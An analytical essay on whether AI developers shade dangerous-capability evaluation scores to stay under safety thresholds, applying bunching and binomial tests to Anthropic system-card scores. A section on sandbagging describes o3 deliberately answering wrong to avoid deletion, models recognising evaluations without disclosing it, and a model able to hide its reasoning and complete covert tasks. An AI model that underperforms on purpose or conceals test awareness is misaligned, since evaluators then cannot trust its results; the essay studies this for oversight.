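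Adjusting for rounding later changed part of this result. Suppose a paper reports an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01. The ratio is 2, just above 1.96. But the unrounded estimate could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025 and the unrounded standard error from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Results rounded this coarsely pile up at whole numbers such as 2, even without *p*-hacking. Kranz and Pütz (2022), in a comment on *Methods Matter*, adjusted for rounding and found that the caliper test's evidence for *p*-hacking at the 5% level disappeared for difference-in-differences. They left out coarsely rounded results, whereas some earlier researchers had filled in the missing digits at random.

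Even perfectly reported statistics need not split evenly around 1.96. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of published research, advises caution with positive caliper tests that pool studies with different designs and power. For example, if every study had 80% power and reported honestly, the typical *z* would be 2.8, so the density of results would still be rising at 1.96. About 54% of the statistics within 0.2 of 1.96 would be above it. With a very large sample, the test would detect this slope, and researchers could mistake it for manipulation.

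### One scale for AI scores

The counterpart of slack for AI scores is the distance to threshold. The simplest version expresses it as a percentage of the threshold, where *s* is the score and *T* the threshold:

*d* = 100 × (*s* − *T*) ÷ *T*

If a lower figure means a more capable model, as with forecasting error, the analyst reverses the sign of the distance, so a negative distance always means that the model has not crossed the threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the model solved 21 of 45 software bugs against a threshold of 22.5, a distance of −6.7%.

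A score's percentage distance from its threshold depends on how the developer chose to express the result. Opus 4.5 passed 93.7% of the basic tests for a compiler it had written, which is 4.1% above the threshold of 90%. Expressed as a failure rate, the same result is 6.3%, which is 37% below the limit of 10%. A window of ±10% around the threshold would include the pass rate but exclude the failure rate.

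Forecasting has the same problem. Anthropic measures it by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome, and converts the error *E* into a score of *e*^(−*E*/30). On the hard version of the task, Opus 4.5 had an error of 5.71 against a threshold of 5.3, so its distance is −7.7% measured by error and −1.4% measured by the converted score.

Dividing the gap by its standard error would avoid some of this, as it does for *z* statistics, but the analyst would still have to decide which variation the error should measure. If the 45 bugs are treated as a sample of all the bugs that a junior engineer might face, the standard error of a 46.7% pass rate is about 7.4 percentage points, and Opus 4.5 is 0.45 standard errors below the line. If the error covers only how the result might change if Anthropic ran the same 45 bugs again, the 10 trials give 450 attempts.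 The standard error is then at most about 2.4 points, which puts the model at least about 1.4 standard errors below the line.

Most published scores come without a margin of error, so an analyst usually cannot make even this choice. One exception in Anthropic's 2025 cards is a test of unusual biology questions, on which Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08, but that test has no clear threshold.

The errors are probably large, because Anthropic has published different scores for the same model on the same test. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave comparison scores for two older models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, that differed from those in the models' own cards. The table has three examples, all best scores from repeated attempts.

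| Test and threshold | Model | Score in its own card | Score in the Sonnet 4.5 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (100×) | Opus 4 | 72.65× | 48.92× |
| Speeding up low-level code (100×) | Opus 4.1 | 58.47× | 66.86× |
| Training a simulated robot (1) | Opus 4 | 1.25 | 0.769 |

Opus 4 was better than Opus 4.1 at speeding up code in the August figures and worse in the later ones. On the robot task, it crossed the threshold in one card and missed it by 23% in another. The cards do not explain these differences, which could come from chance or from changes in the set-up. The best score from many attempts is especially unstable because it depends on a single lucky run. When Opus 4.1 crossed the robot threshold, it did so in only one of 30 attempts.

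Noise this large is a serious obstacle, as it was for loan covenants. If rerunning a test can move a score by 20% or more, a developer could adjust several scores by 3% in its favor without leaving a visible cluster.

### The Opus 4.5 card

The Opus 4.5 card has eight scores within 10% of a threshold that it states as a number. The table orders them by distance.

| Test | Score | Threshold | Distance |
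|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting error, hard version | 5.71 | 5.3 | −7.7% |
| Software bugs solved | 21 | 22.5 | −6.7% |
| Virology protocol trial | 1.97× | 2× | −1.5% |
| **Threshold** | | | **0** |
| AI research tasks, suite 2 | 0.604 | 0.6 | +0.7% |
| Forecasting error, easy version | 5.66 | 5.8 | +2.4% |
| Compiler, basic tests | 93.7% | 90% | +4.1% |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.845 | 0.8 | +5.6% |
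| Improving a weaker model's play | 0.975 | 0.9 | +8.3% |

Three scores are on the side that avoids extra safeguards and five are on the other side. The one-sided binomial test gives the probability of three or more heads in eight tosses of a fair coin. The probability of fewer than three heads is (1 + 8 + 28)/256, or 37/256, so the *p*-value is 219/256, or about 0.86, which gives no sign of bunching. This is only weak evidence against bunching, because with eight scores the test would miss a real two-to-one excess about four times in five.

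The window of 10% is arbitrary. Degiannakis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative Approach to Detect Earnings Management to Meet or Beat Benchmarks*, list the bar widths that earlier researchers used for earnings, and the widest was four times the narrowest. An analyst who tries several windows and reports only the most striking one is *p*-hacking in the way that Brodeur and colleagues set out to detect. It is better to report them all:

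| Version of the count | Not crossed | Crossed | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | 3 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Within 3% | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Within 3%, using Anthropic's converted forecasting score | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Within 10%, with the game-playing average in place of the best score | 4 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Within 10%, with all three best-attempt crossings moved below the line | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Only thresholds with consequences | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

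Anthropic reported the best attempt for three of the five crossings: the easy forecasting task, the virology task and the game-playing task (improving a weaker model's play). On the game-playing task, the average was below 0.9, so using it instead moves that score to the other side of the threshold. The card does not state whether the average is within 10% of the threshold. If it is, the split becomes four crossings and four non-crossings. If it is further away, the score drops out of the window, leaving four crossings and three non-crossings.

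The card's text gives no averages for the other two. In the worst case, both would also fall just below their thresholds, and the six-to-two split would have a *p*-value of 0.14, which is still not significant. This case also shows that, depending on the reporting rule, the same attempts by the same model could produce a count that leans towards crossing or one that leans heavily towards falling short.

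A developer has no reason to shade a score if crossing the threshold has no consequences, and most of the eight thresholds had lost their force by November 2025. Anthropic listed the results of its first suite of AI research tasks only "for completeness", which removes the forecasting, compiler and game-playing scores from the pool. The 0.8 threshold for the virology task was a signal for the AI Safety Level 3 protections, which Opus models had had since May. The software-bug threshold was a checkpoint for a security standard that Anthropic had already met, and the company conceded when it released Sonnet 4.5 that its models were "arguably at this point".

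That leaves two scores: 1.97 on the protocol trial, just below the threshold of 2, and 0.604 on the second research suite, just above the threshold of 0.6. An outsider looking for shading would naturally pick out the 1.97, and a slightly lower control-group average would have raised it to the threshold. Participants who used Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 on average, so a ratio of 1.97 implies that the control group averaged about 0.339. If the control group had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have been exactly 2.

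The design of the trial also affected the ratio. Anthropic gave both groups four days, up from two in its earlier trial of Opus 4, and the control group in the longer trial scored higher. Anthropic was right to use each trial's own control group, because comparing Opus 4.5 with people who had half as much time would have been unfair. The figures for Opus 4 imply that its control group averaged about 0.274, and against that average Opus 4.5's ratio would have been about 2.4, well past the threshold.

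The 0.604 is as close to its threshold as the 1.97 is to its own, but it falls on the side that counts against the company. Anthropic had set the 0.6 threshold and chosen how to weight the tasks. A small change in the weights could presumably have brought the score under 0.6, but Anthropic published it as a crossing.

### Most scores jump over the threshold

Few scores land near a threshold because models often improve a lot between releases. The clearest case is a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, where the threshold is an average speed-up of 4×. Opus 4 achieved 2.99× in May 2025, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) reported 2.84× for Opus 4.1 in August, and Opus 4.5 achieved 16.53× in November. None of the three came within 25% of the threshold, and Sonnet 4.5, released between the last two, scored 38% above it.

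If the new score was equally likely to fall anywhere between the Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 scores on a logarithmic scale, it had roughly an 11% chance of landing within 10% of the 4× line. That window runs from 3.6× to 4.4×, a ratio of 1.22, while the jump from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is a ratio of 5.8, so the chance is ln 1.22 ÷ ln 5.8.

Progress on other tests was less abrupt, as the table shows. Bold marks scores within 10% of the threshold.

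| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up model training | 4× | 2.99× | 2.84× | 5.5× | 16.53× |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 72.65× | 58.47× | **108.64×** | 252.42× |
| Improving a weaker model's play | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.425 | **0.850** | **0.975** |
| AI research tasks, suite 2 | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.507 | 0.514 | **0.604** |
| Software bugs solved | 50% | 39.5% | 43.8% | **45.3%** | **46.7%** |

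(Anthropic did not run the second research suite for the Opus 4.1 release. The 0.507 comes from the Sonnet 4.5 card.)

The software-bug scores are the most suggestive of a developer holding back. They rose by 4.3 points, then 1.5, then 1.4, and stayed under 50%. But one test cannot show bunching, and the slowdown has other possible explanations. As a model solves the easier bugs, the remaining ones are harder, and a few may be nearly impossible. Anthropic also changed the set from 42 bugs to 45 between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

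Loans are much easier to study in this respect. Lenders set covenants close to a company's current figures, which change gradually, so thousands of companies are near their limits in any quarter. A capability threshold stays fixed while models improve quickly, so only one or two releases might score close to it on each test.

Developers also stop reporting tests once models pass them. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic gave low priority to tests that models had already saturated and reported autonomy results only for the rest. It noted that the model was below critical thresholds on all of those. Choosing only unsaturated tests makes that result likely, because models usually still score below the threshold on them. Pooling such a release with others adds an excess of low scores that shading did not cause.

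### Sixteen scores from five models

An analyst can extend the same count to four earlier models: Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The table includes every score less than 10% away from a threshold that Anthropic stated for that test.

| Model | Not crossed | Crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | none | Virology task 1 (0.83 against 0.8) |
| Sonnet 4 | Hard forecasting (5.8 against 5.3) | none |
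| Opus 4.1 | none | Virology task 1 (0.86 against 0.8) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Software bugs (20.4 against 22.5); compiler, basic tests (81.7% against 90%); game-playing (0.850 against 0.9) | Low-level code (108.64× against 100×); hard forecasting (5.30 against 5.3) |
| Opus 4.5 | 3 scores | 5 scores |
| **Total** | **7** | **9** |

A fair coin gives at least seven heads in 16 tosses 77% of the time, so the larger count shows no excess on the favourable side either. Three more scores are exactly 10% away from a threshold, one below and two above. Including them makes the split eight below and eleven above, with a *p*-value of 0.82.

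One of the crossings carried real consequences, because Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the virology task before any Claude model had the stronger protections.

The total also depends on a threshold that the cards leave unclear. For the easy forecasting task, the Opus 4.5 card gives a human baseline of 5.8. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had errors of 6.02, 6.0 and 5.91, all slightly worse. Yet according to the captions in their own cards, these models met the easy threshold. The threshold may have been looser at the time, or the captions may be wrong. If the analyst uses 5.8, the three scores fall just short, the split is ten near misses to nine near crossings, and the *p*-value is 0.50. If the analyst follows the captions and counts the three scores as near crossings, the split is seven to twelve and the *p*-value is 0.92.

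Neither reading produces a significant result, but three scores that share one uncertain threshold were enough to move the *p*-value that far. Researchers had the same problem with loan covenants, on a much larger scale. An analyst who saved time by taking each threshold from the latest card would put these three scores on the side that looks suspicious.

The mixing of scores from different versions of a model, already a problem with the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 cards, gets worse with five models. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested only the final version and a variant trained from it without safeguards. For Sonnet 4, the card's summary puts the model at about the threshold on the robot task, but the detailed results give a best score of 0.35 and explain that an earlier version had scored right at the threshold. An analyst using the card could therefore record either a near miss or a score 65% below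 the threshold.

### Coarse scores

Some tests cannot produce scores close to the threshold. In a single run of 45 software bugs with a threshold of 22.5, the nearest possible scores are 22 and 23, each 2.2% from the threshold, so a window of ±2% would always be empty. Averaging over 10 trials solves this by allowing scores in steps of a tenth of a bug.

Staff surveys are coarser. Anthropic asked four people whether Opus 4 could replace a junior researcher and asked seven people the same about Sonnet 4.5, and its threshold was half of them saying yes. With four people, the only possible result within 10% of the threshold is exactly half. With seven, no result is that close, so the survey could not have added to a count of near misses however people answered. Nobody said yes in either survey. One of the computational biology tasks is coarser still, because each attempt earns either 0 or 1.

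Rounding matters most for scores at the threshold. Sonnet 4.5's error of 5.30 on the hard forecasting task equals the published threshold of 5.3, and Anthropic described the model as just meeting it. A threshold printed as 5.3 could be anything from 5.25 to 5.35, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the model was slightly better or slightly worse than the expert solution. An analyst who followed Kranz and Pütz would drop the score, which changes the total to seven against eight and the *p*-value to 0.70. With 16 scores, any rule that removes ambiguous ones soon leaves too few to test.

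### Scores that move together

The binomial test treats each score as a separate toss of a coin, but these scores depend on one another in several ways.

The scores come from the same models, and a model that is better at writing code will probably do better on the compiler, the game-playing task and the software bugs. This is why Opus 4.5 had five of the nine crossings. If Anthropic had released a slightly weaker model, several of those five might have been near misses.

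Successive models also take the same tests, and each tends to perform like its predecessor, so the second score on a test adds much less information than the first. All three scores near the virology threshold crossed it (0.83, 0.86 and 0.845), while both scores near the software-bug threshold missed it.

The two forecasting scores in the Opus 4.5 card come from easier and harder versions of one problem. The protocol trial has two thresholds, and the same participants produced both results. (The other one, the average number of critical errors, was far enough from its threshold to stay out of the window.)

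A single decision about elicitation can shift several scores. On the second research suite, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, both lower than the 0.440 scored by the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic suggested this might be partly because it had optimised its prompts and settings mainly for Sonnet 3.7. Neither score was near the threshold, but if the same thing happened on a suite where models were close to it, two releases would appear just below the threshold because of one unchanged set of prompts.

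This dependence makes lopsided counts more common than they would be with independent coin tosses. If eight scores from one model all fell below their thresholds, the binomial test would give a *p*-value of 0.4%, but the model might simply have been a little weaker than the developer expected when it set the thresholds.

The 16 scores come from five models, in groups of one, one, one, five and eight. If scores from the same model have a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction for grouping multiplies the variance by about 3.4, so the 16 scores carry about as much information as five independent ones. Five independent scores can reach significance in a one-sided test only if all five are on the predicted side. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, since five models are too few to estimate it.

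Grouping the 16 scores by test gives a similar result. Of the nine tests, three had mostly misses near the line, four had mostly crossings, and two were evenly divided. Without the two ties, the split is three to four and the *p*-value is 0.77. This calculation treats the tests as independent, which they are not, because the same few models took all of them.

Adding Anthropic's 2026 cards would not help much. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would add two more crossings within 10% of the threshold on the second research suite, but Anthropic did not use the Mythos Preview result to make its decision. A larger set of independent scores would have to come from other developers, and few of them publish both a score and a numerical threshold for the same test.

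## Would a cluster below a threshold show manipulation, and would its absence clear a developer?

The 16 scores from Anthropic's 2025 system cards showed no excess below the thresholds, but 16 scores are too few to show much. Even with several hundred independent scores, an analyst might accuse innocent developers if the scores clustered below the thresholds, or, if they didn't, clear developers that had manipulated their results in ways that don't show up in a histogram.

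### How honest scores can cluster

A rule-out test is useful only while models score below its threshold, so a developer that introduces one will naturally put the threshold above its current model's score. If the next model is only slightly better, it will fall just short.

Scores can cluster below a threshold even if no developer manipulates them. Suppose developers place each threshold eight points above the current model's score, and the next model gains five points on average, with a standard deviation of four. Two-thirds of the scores within four points of the threshold will then be below it. A binomial test on 58 such scores would show a significant excess below the threshold about four times in five.

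The imbalance shrinks in a narrower window. Within one point of the threshold, only 55% of these honest scores are below it, because the size of an honest gain varies smoothly, with no jump at the threshold. Shaded scores should fall just below the threshold, so the excess there should persist or grow as the window narrows. An analyst with too few scores to narrow the window could instead compare thresholds that were set in different ways. The 22.1% threshold on the virology questions is the average score of human experts, so it doesn't depend on how well the last model did. Shading would produce a cluster below that kind of threshold too, but the practice of setting thresholds based on the last model's score would not. The analyst also has to exclude the score the developer already had when it chose the threshold, since that score was bound to be below it.

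Slow progress can also produce a cluster without manipulation. If each model is only a little better than the last, several releases in a row can score just under the same threshold. Anthropic acknowledged a related danger when it declined to treat its test of unusual biology questions as a strong rule-out, warning of a "frog-boiling effect" in which small changes hide the crossing of an important threshold.

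If progress is merely slow, a model's score should rise at about the same pace as its scores on similar tests that have no safety threshold, but if the developer is shading, the score should stall near the threshold while the others keep rising. Anthropic's software-bug test allows a rough check because its 45 hard bugs come from a public set of 500 problems, and Anthropic also reports scores on the full set, which has no safety threshold. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the score on the full set rose 3.7 points, from 77.2% to 80.9%, while the score on the hard bugs rose 1.4 points, to 46.7%, against a threshold of 50%.

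The apparent stall is a shortfall of 2.3 points, or about one bug in 45, and the standard error of each hard-bug score could be as large as 2.4 points. Even with the full 3.7-point gain, Opus 4.5 would have reached only 49.0%. There is also no strong reason to expect equal gains on harder bugs. The comparison gives no evidence of shading, though one pair of models could hardly have provided much.

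Release timing can produce a sharper pattern. A developer might release a model while it is still below a threshold and save the next big improvement for a later release. The distribution of published scores could then jump at the threshold even if every score were accurate, just as the distribution of vote tallies in the House of Representatives jumps at 50% partly because of the choice of which bills reach the floor.

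Whether releasing a model before its score crosses a threshold counts as manipulation is partly a matter of definition. It resembles a company postponing maintenance to report a profit, except that a model released early really is less capable, which is roughly what the threshold was meant to achieve. If developers published scores for every version they tested during training, timing would show up as scores that run smoothly across the threshold, with the released models all below it. Retesting the released model would also distinguish timing from understated scores, because the new score should match an accurate original and exceed an understated one.

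### When the model holds back

A model might keep its own score low without the developer knowing, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, Joe O'Brien's report from the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

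A model like this would cause bunching only if it knew roughly where the threshold was and could aim just below it. That is conceivable, because developers publish many of their thresholds and a later model could learn them in training. A model that simply tried to look weak would probably fail by a wide margin, as o3 did, and so score far below the threshold.

Evidence for this explanation would come from the model's behaviour. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists some signs: correct reasoning followed by a deliberately wrong answer, uneven results on equally hard tasks, and scores that are consistently lower on benchmarks than on real work. The first sign need not appear if the developer shaded the score. The other two are less useful, since weak elicitation can also make a model do worse on a benchmark than at work. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025)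 proposes a statistical test to distinguish sandbagging from a real lack of ability using only the sequence of rewards the model earns, so an outsider could apply it without access to the model.

Reading a model's reasoning works only while the model writes down what it is doing. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute that O'Brien cites, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recognised evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging, but also that the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling the content of its own reasoning and at completing covert tasks without detection. Those abilities make the monitoring result less reassuring than it would be for a weaker model.

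### Manipulation has to push one way

McCrary warns that his test may not be informative unless everyone who manipulates a number moves it in the same direction. He calls this monotonic manipulation, meaning that either *R* ≥ *R*₀ for everybody or *R* ≤ *R*₀ for everybody, where *R* is the recorded value and *R*₀ is the value a person would have had without any programme.

His example is a school that sends pupils to summer classes if they fail an exam. The classes help half the pupils and harm the other half, and the teachers who mark the exam know which are which. They lower the marks of pupils who barely passed and would benefit, and raise the marks of pupils who barely failed and would be harmed. If they move equal numbers each way, the number of pupils on each side of the pass mark doesn't change, so the density test doesn't detect the manipulation.

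AI developers may push scores up as well as down, since a high score can attract customers and investors. *Against credulous AI hype* argued that Anthropic described the abilities of its Mythos model before releasing it to build excitement ahead of the company's stock market listing. That is a suspicion about motive, not evidence that anyone inflated a score. If some developers did inflate scores, theirs would offset the scores of developers that pushed theirs down.

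Suppose 100 honest scores near a threshold split evenly, 50 on each side. If developers lower ten of them from above the threshold to below it, the split becomes 60 to 40, and the one-sided binomial test gives a *p*-value of 0.028. If other developers also raise four scores from below to above, the split is 56 to 44 and the *p*-value is 0.14, so the test no longer detects manipulation at the usual 5% level. An analyst could reduce this problem by testing each kind of risk separately, because developers gain more from a high score in some fields than in others.

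Reporting conventions can have the same effect without any motive to manipulate scores. Pooling scores from developers that publish their best attempt with scores from developers that publish a single attempt would mix upward and downward shifts unrelated to the threshold.

Caution, by contrast, changes the decision but not the score. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections as a precaution. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the mixed evidence behind that choice. People who used Claude Opus 4 to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon scored much higher than people with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial the year before, with eight participants and an older model, access to Claude made no detectable difference, and everyone did surprisingly well.

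A developer that behaves this way has little to gain by shading its scores, because it will adopt the safeguards at about the same point whether it scores above or below the threshold. Its scores would spread smoothly across the threshold. Pooling them with scores from a developer that does shade would partly hide that developer's cluster.

### Shading that leaves no cluster

A density test can detect only manipulation that depends on knowing where the score will land. McCrary distinguishes complete manipulation, where people control a number exactly, from partial manipulation, where they influence it but chance also affects it. With partial manipulation, someone near the threshold is about as likely to land just above it as just below, so the density doesn't jump there.

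A developer that reruns a test until the score drops below a 50% threshold has nearly complete control over which side of the threshold the score lands on. If a developer instead puts little effort into elicitation from the start, it doesn't know whether the result will be 49% or 51%, and the whole distribution of scores shifts down but stays smooth.

These shifts can be far larger than any gap a bunching test would look for. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives several examples. On a subset of tasks from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, Anthropic scored one of its models at 0.21, while METR had earlier scored the same model at 0.51. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. When other researchers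 repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

None of this shows intent. Anthropic had noted that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Google corrected its own figure upwards. But a company that wanted low scores would produce the same smooth distribution as one that was merely careless, so both would pass a bunching test.

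Moving the threshold has a similar effect. Claude Mythos Preview's result crosses Anthropic's 2025 threshold for critical errors in the virology protocol trial by 4%, which is inside the 10% window. It falls short of the 2026 threshold by 139%, so it drops out of the sample. An analyst who records only the current threshold misses this near crossing, even if there were good reasons for the change.

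A threshold can also be set too high for any model to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) question a threshold in the system card for Opus 4. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet, who scored 25%, so reaching it would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg note that this might make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the card did not give the range. If 100% is the maximum, no model could cross the threshold, and no cluster could form beneath it.

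A developer that publishes no scores cannot show a cluster below a threshold. *China Economic Review* (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of them, and only nine had one available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813, though the companies may have tested privately. Disclosure also varies among Western developers. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not share the results. Any bunching test would therefore draw nearly all its data from the developers that disclose most, and nearly all the suspicion would fall on them.

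Finally, a developer can report every score accurately but interpret the scores in its own favour. This has become more important as developers rely more on judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, with "some uncertainty". If Anthropic had leaned towards the convenient answer in either case, a density test would not have detected it, because the bias would have affected the conclusion and not the scores.

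### A line crossed without consequence

Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the second suite of AI research tasks, above the rule-out threshold of 0.6. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold, because it could not replace a junior researcher.

On the more charitable reading, the threshold worked as Anthropic had designed it to. A model that fails most of the suite's scaled-down research tasks could not do a researcher's job, but a model that passes might still be unable to do it. Anthropic wrote that scores above 0.6 "would require closer scrutiny", and it followed up with a staff survey and an assessment of how the model handled long projects. A separate internal team reviewed and criticised the evaluators' report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

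A less charitable reading is that the thresholds did not constrain Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier rule-outs relied on automated tests with defined tasks. Once Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the thresholds on those tests, Anthropic kept the conclusion and changed the evidence for it. It also found it reassuring that the model had "just barely reached" the thresholds. That is a fair description of the 0.604 score, but the same model had far exceeded the thresholds for speeding up model training and low-level code.

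The record since then doesn't show which reading is right. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also scored above 0.6, and Anthropic reached the same verdict each time. That would happen if none of the models could do a researcher's job, but also if Anthropic were ignoring the line. Knowing in advance what finding would reverse the verdict would help. Anthropic set a rule for its survey before deciding, which counts in favour of the first reading, although the rule was lenient. In biology, Anthropic added protections for Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a danger, so its thresholds have affected its decisions at least once.

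The disagreement matters less for a bunching test than it might seem, because crossing 0.6 had little consequence for Anthropic on either reading. For the same reason, the published 0.604 is weaker evidence of Anthropic's honesty than it first appears. Reporting a score just over the threshold is much more impressive when the report will delay a release than when it leads to a survey.

Other thresholds have worked the same way. Opus 4.5 scored 0.732 on bioinformatics questions where PhD-level experts scored 0.623, and Anthropic described the result as an early signal that did not amount to significant acceleration. In September 2026, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training was tested on running an online influence campaign and scored within the range associated with Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models had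 saturated the test and the targets were simulated people. Those objections are reasonable, but if a low score counts as reassurance and a high score counts as inconclusive, the test can only clear a model. Evidence of danger then has to come from elsewhere, and outsiders may not be able to see it.

### Do the scores support the conclusions?

Most published criticism concerns the step from score to conclusion, which a bunching test does not examine. Stein-Perlman argued that the reports OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025 rarely explained why the results indicated safety. OpenAI reported that its o3 model did well on one biology test, which it considered close to saturation, and matched or clearly beat human experts on three others. It concluded that o3 was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices but did not say what score would have shown that the model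 could do so. Google published results on six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison. Anthropic stated that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern but mostly did not say which tests that conclusion was based on.

He also found that Anthropic had been inconsistent about a set of laboratory-knowledge questions. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had declared the questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. In the card for the Claude 4 models, it reported that those models scored below the threshold on the same questions and did not mention the earlier statement.

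One reader replying to the post thought Anthropic's high thresholds "reasonably defensible" because current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, and so are weak evidence of what a model can do in practice. But the reader could not see why, on that view, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as potentially dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. Another suspected that companies try to do well on capability benchmarks and badly on risk benchmarks. Stein-Perlman himself doubted that the results had much effect on safeguards or release decisions. If he is right, developers have less reason to shade their scores than the written frameworks imply.

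Ho and Berg looked at eight developers and were more sympathetic to their conclusions, though not to their reporting. Half had released no information about biological testing. Even where developers had published details, outsiders had to take most of the results on trust. The companies may be withholding some details to avoid helping attackers, but Ho and Berg doubted this explained everything, since knowing a test's range of possible scores would not help a terrorist. They nevertheless judged that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its stronger protections for Opus 4, because the available tests could not rule out the danger.

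Anthropic's later decisions drew similar comments. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing that model under the existing protections but thought Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and would not reliably get the next answer right. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, another LessWrong post, objected that the decision rested mainly on a staff survey even though the model had far exceeded a threshold for speeding up code.

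None of these critics claimed that a developer had falsified a score. If their criticisms are right, a perfectly smooth distribution of scores would not rule out the problems they describe.

### What outside testers could add

Accounting researchers also had to look beyond the histogram, for example by checking whether suspicious profits reversed the following year. A capability score has no following year to check, but an independent team can retest the model. If the developer understated the score, that team should get a higher one when it tests the same model with full effort.

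A higher score from outside testers would not be enough to show manipulation, because they may be better at elicitation, as METR seems to have been on RE-Bench. Outsiders should beat a generally careless developer's scores by about the same margin on every test, but if the developer shades its scores to stay under its thresholds, the margin should be much larger on tests where it reported a score just below one. That pattern would be hard to explain innocently. Slow progress, release timing and a threshold set just above the last model's score would all leave the developer's figures accurate, so the extra margin near the threshold should be close to zero.

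Small differences would still need careful interpretation, because competent testers disagree for ordinary reasons. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's answers on a public web-search test with a different grading prompt, the score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%. Anthropic thought the original grader had marked some correct answers wrong. A gap of that size between a developer's score and an outside tester's would be unremarkable.

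Outside testers have rarely been able to make such comparisons. Ho and Berg noted in 2025 that, apart from saturated public benchmarks, outsiders seldom knew how one company's model would do on another company's test. The UK institute had published results for five models without naming them. O'Brien argues that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research lack the time and access to test frontier models rigorously, and wants common standards for both. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that questions remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. An evaluator that depends on a company for access or money might share some of the company's reluctance to find a high score.

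Retesting would also not catch a model that holds back without the developer's involvement. If the model recognises an outsider's test as readily as the developer's, it will underperform on both, and the two low scores will agree. An analyst could correctly conclude from this that the developer was honest, but wrongly conclude that the model was weak. To detect the underperformance, the outside team would need to examine the model's reasoning or internal workings.

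## What data would make the test workable?

A bunching test works best when many organisations report the same measure and face the same threshold. Dangerous-capability scores are far from meeting these conditions, but AI regulation already uses one such measure, training compute, which is the total number of operations used to train a model. Several laws attach duties to models that exceed a fixed amount of training compute.

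### A line that applies to everyone

The EU's AI Act sets its training compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching the EU threshold would take about 5,300 A100s running for ten weeks.

Above the 10²⁵ line, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose "systemic risk", and the developer takes on several duties at once. According to a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, the developer has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, with fines of up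 to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Because these duties all begin at 10²⁵, that line is a much sharper notch than any capability score. US state laws such as California's SB 53 use a higher line, 10²⁶.

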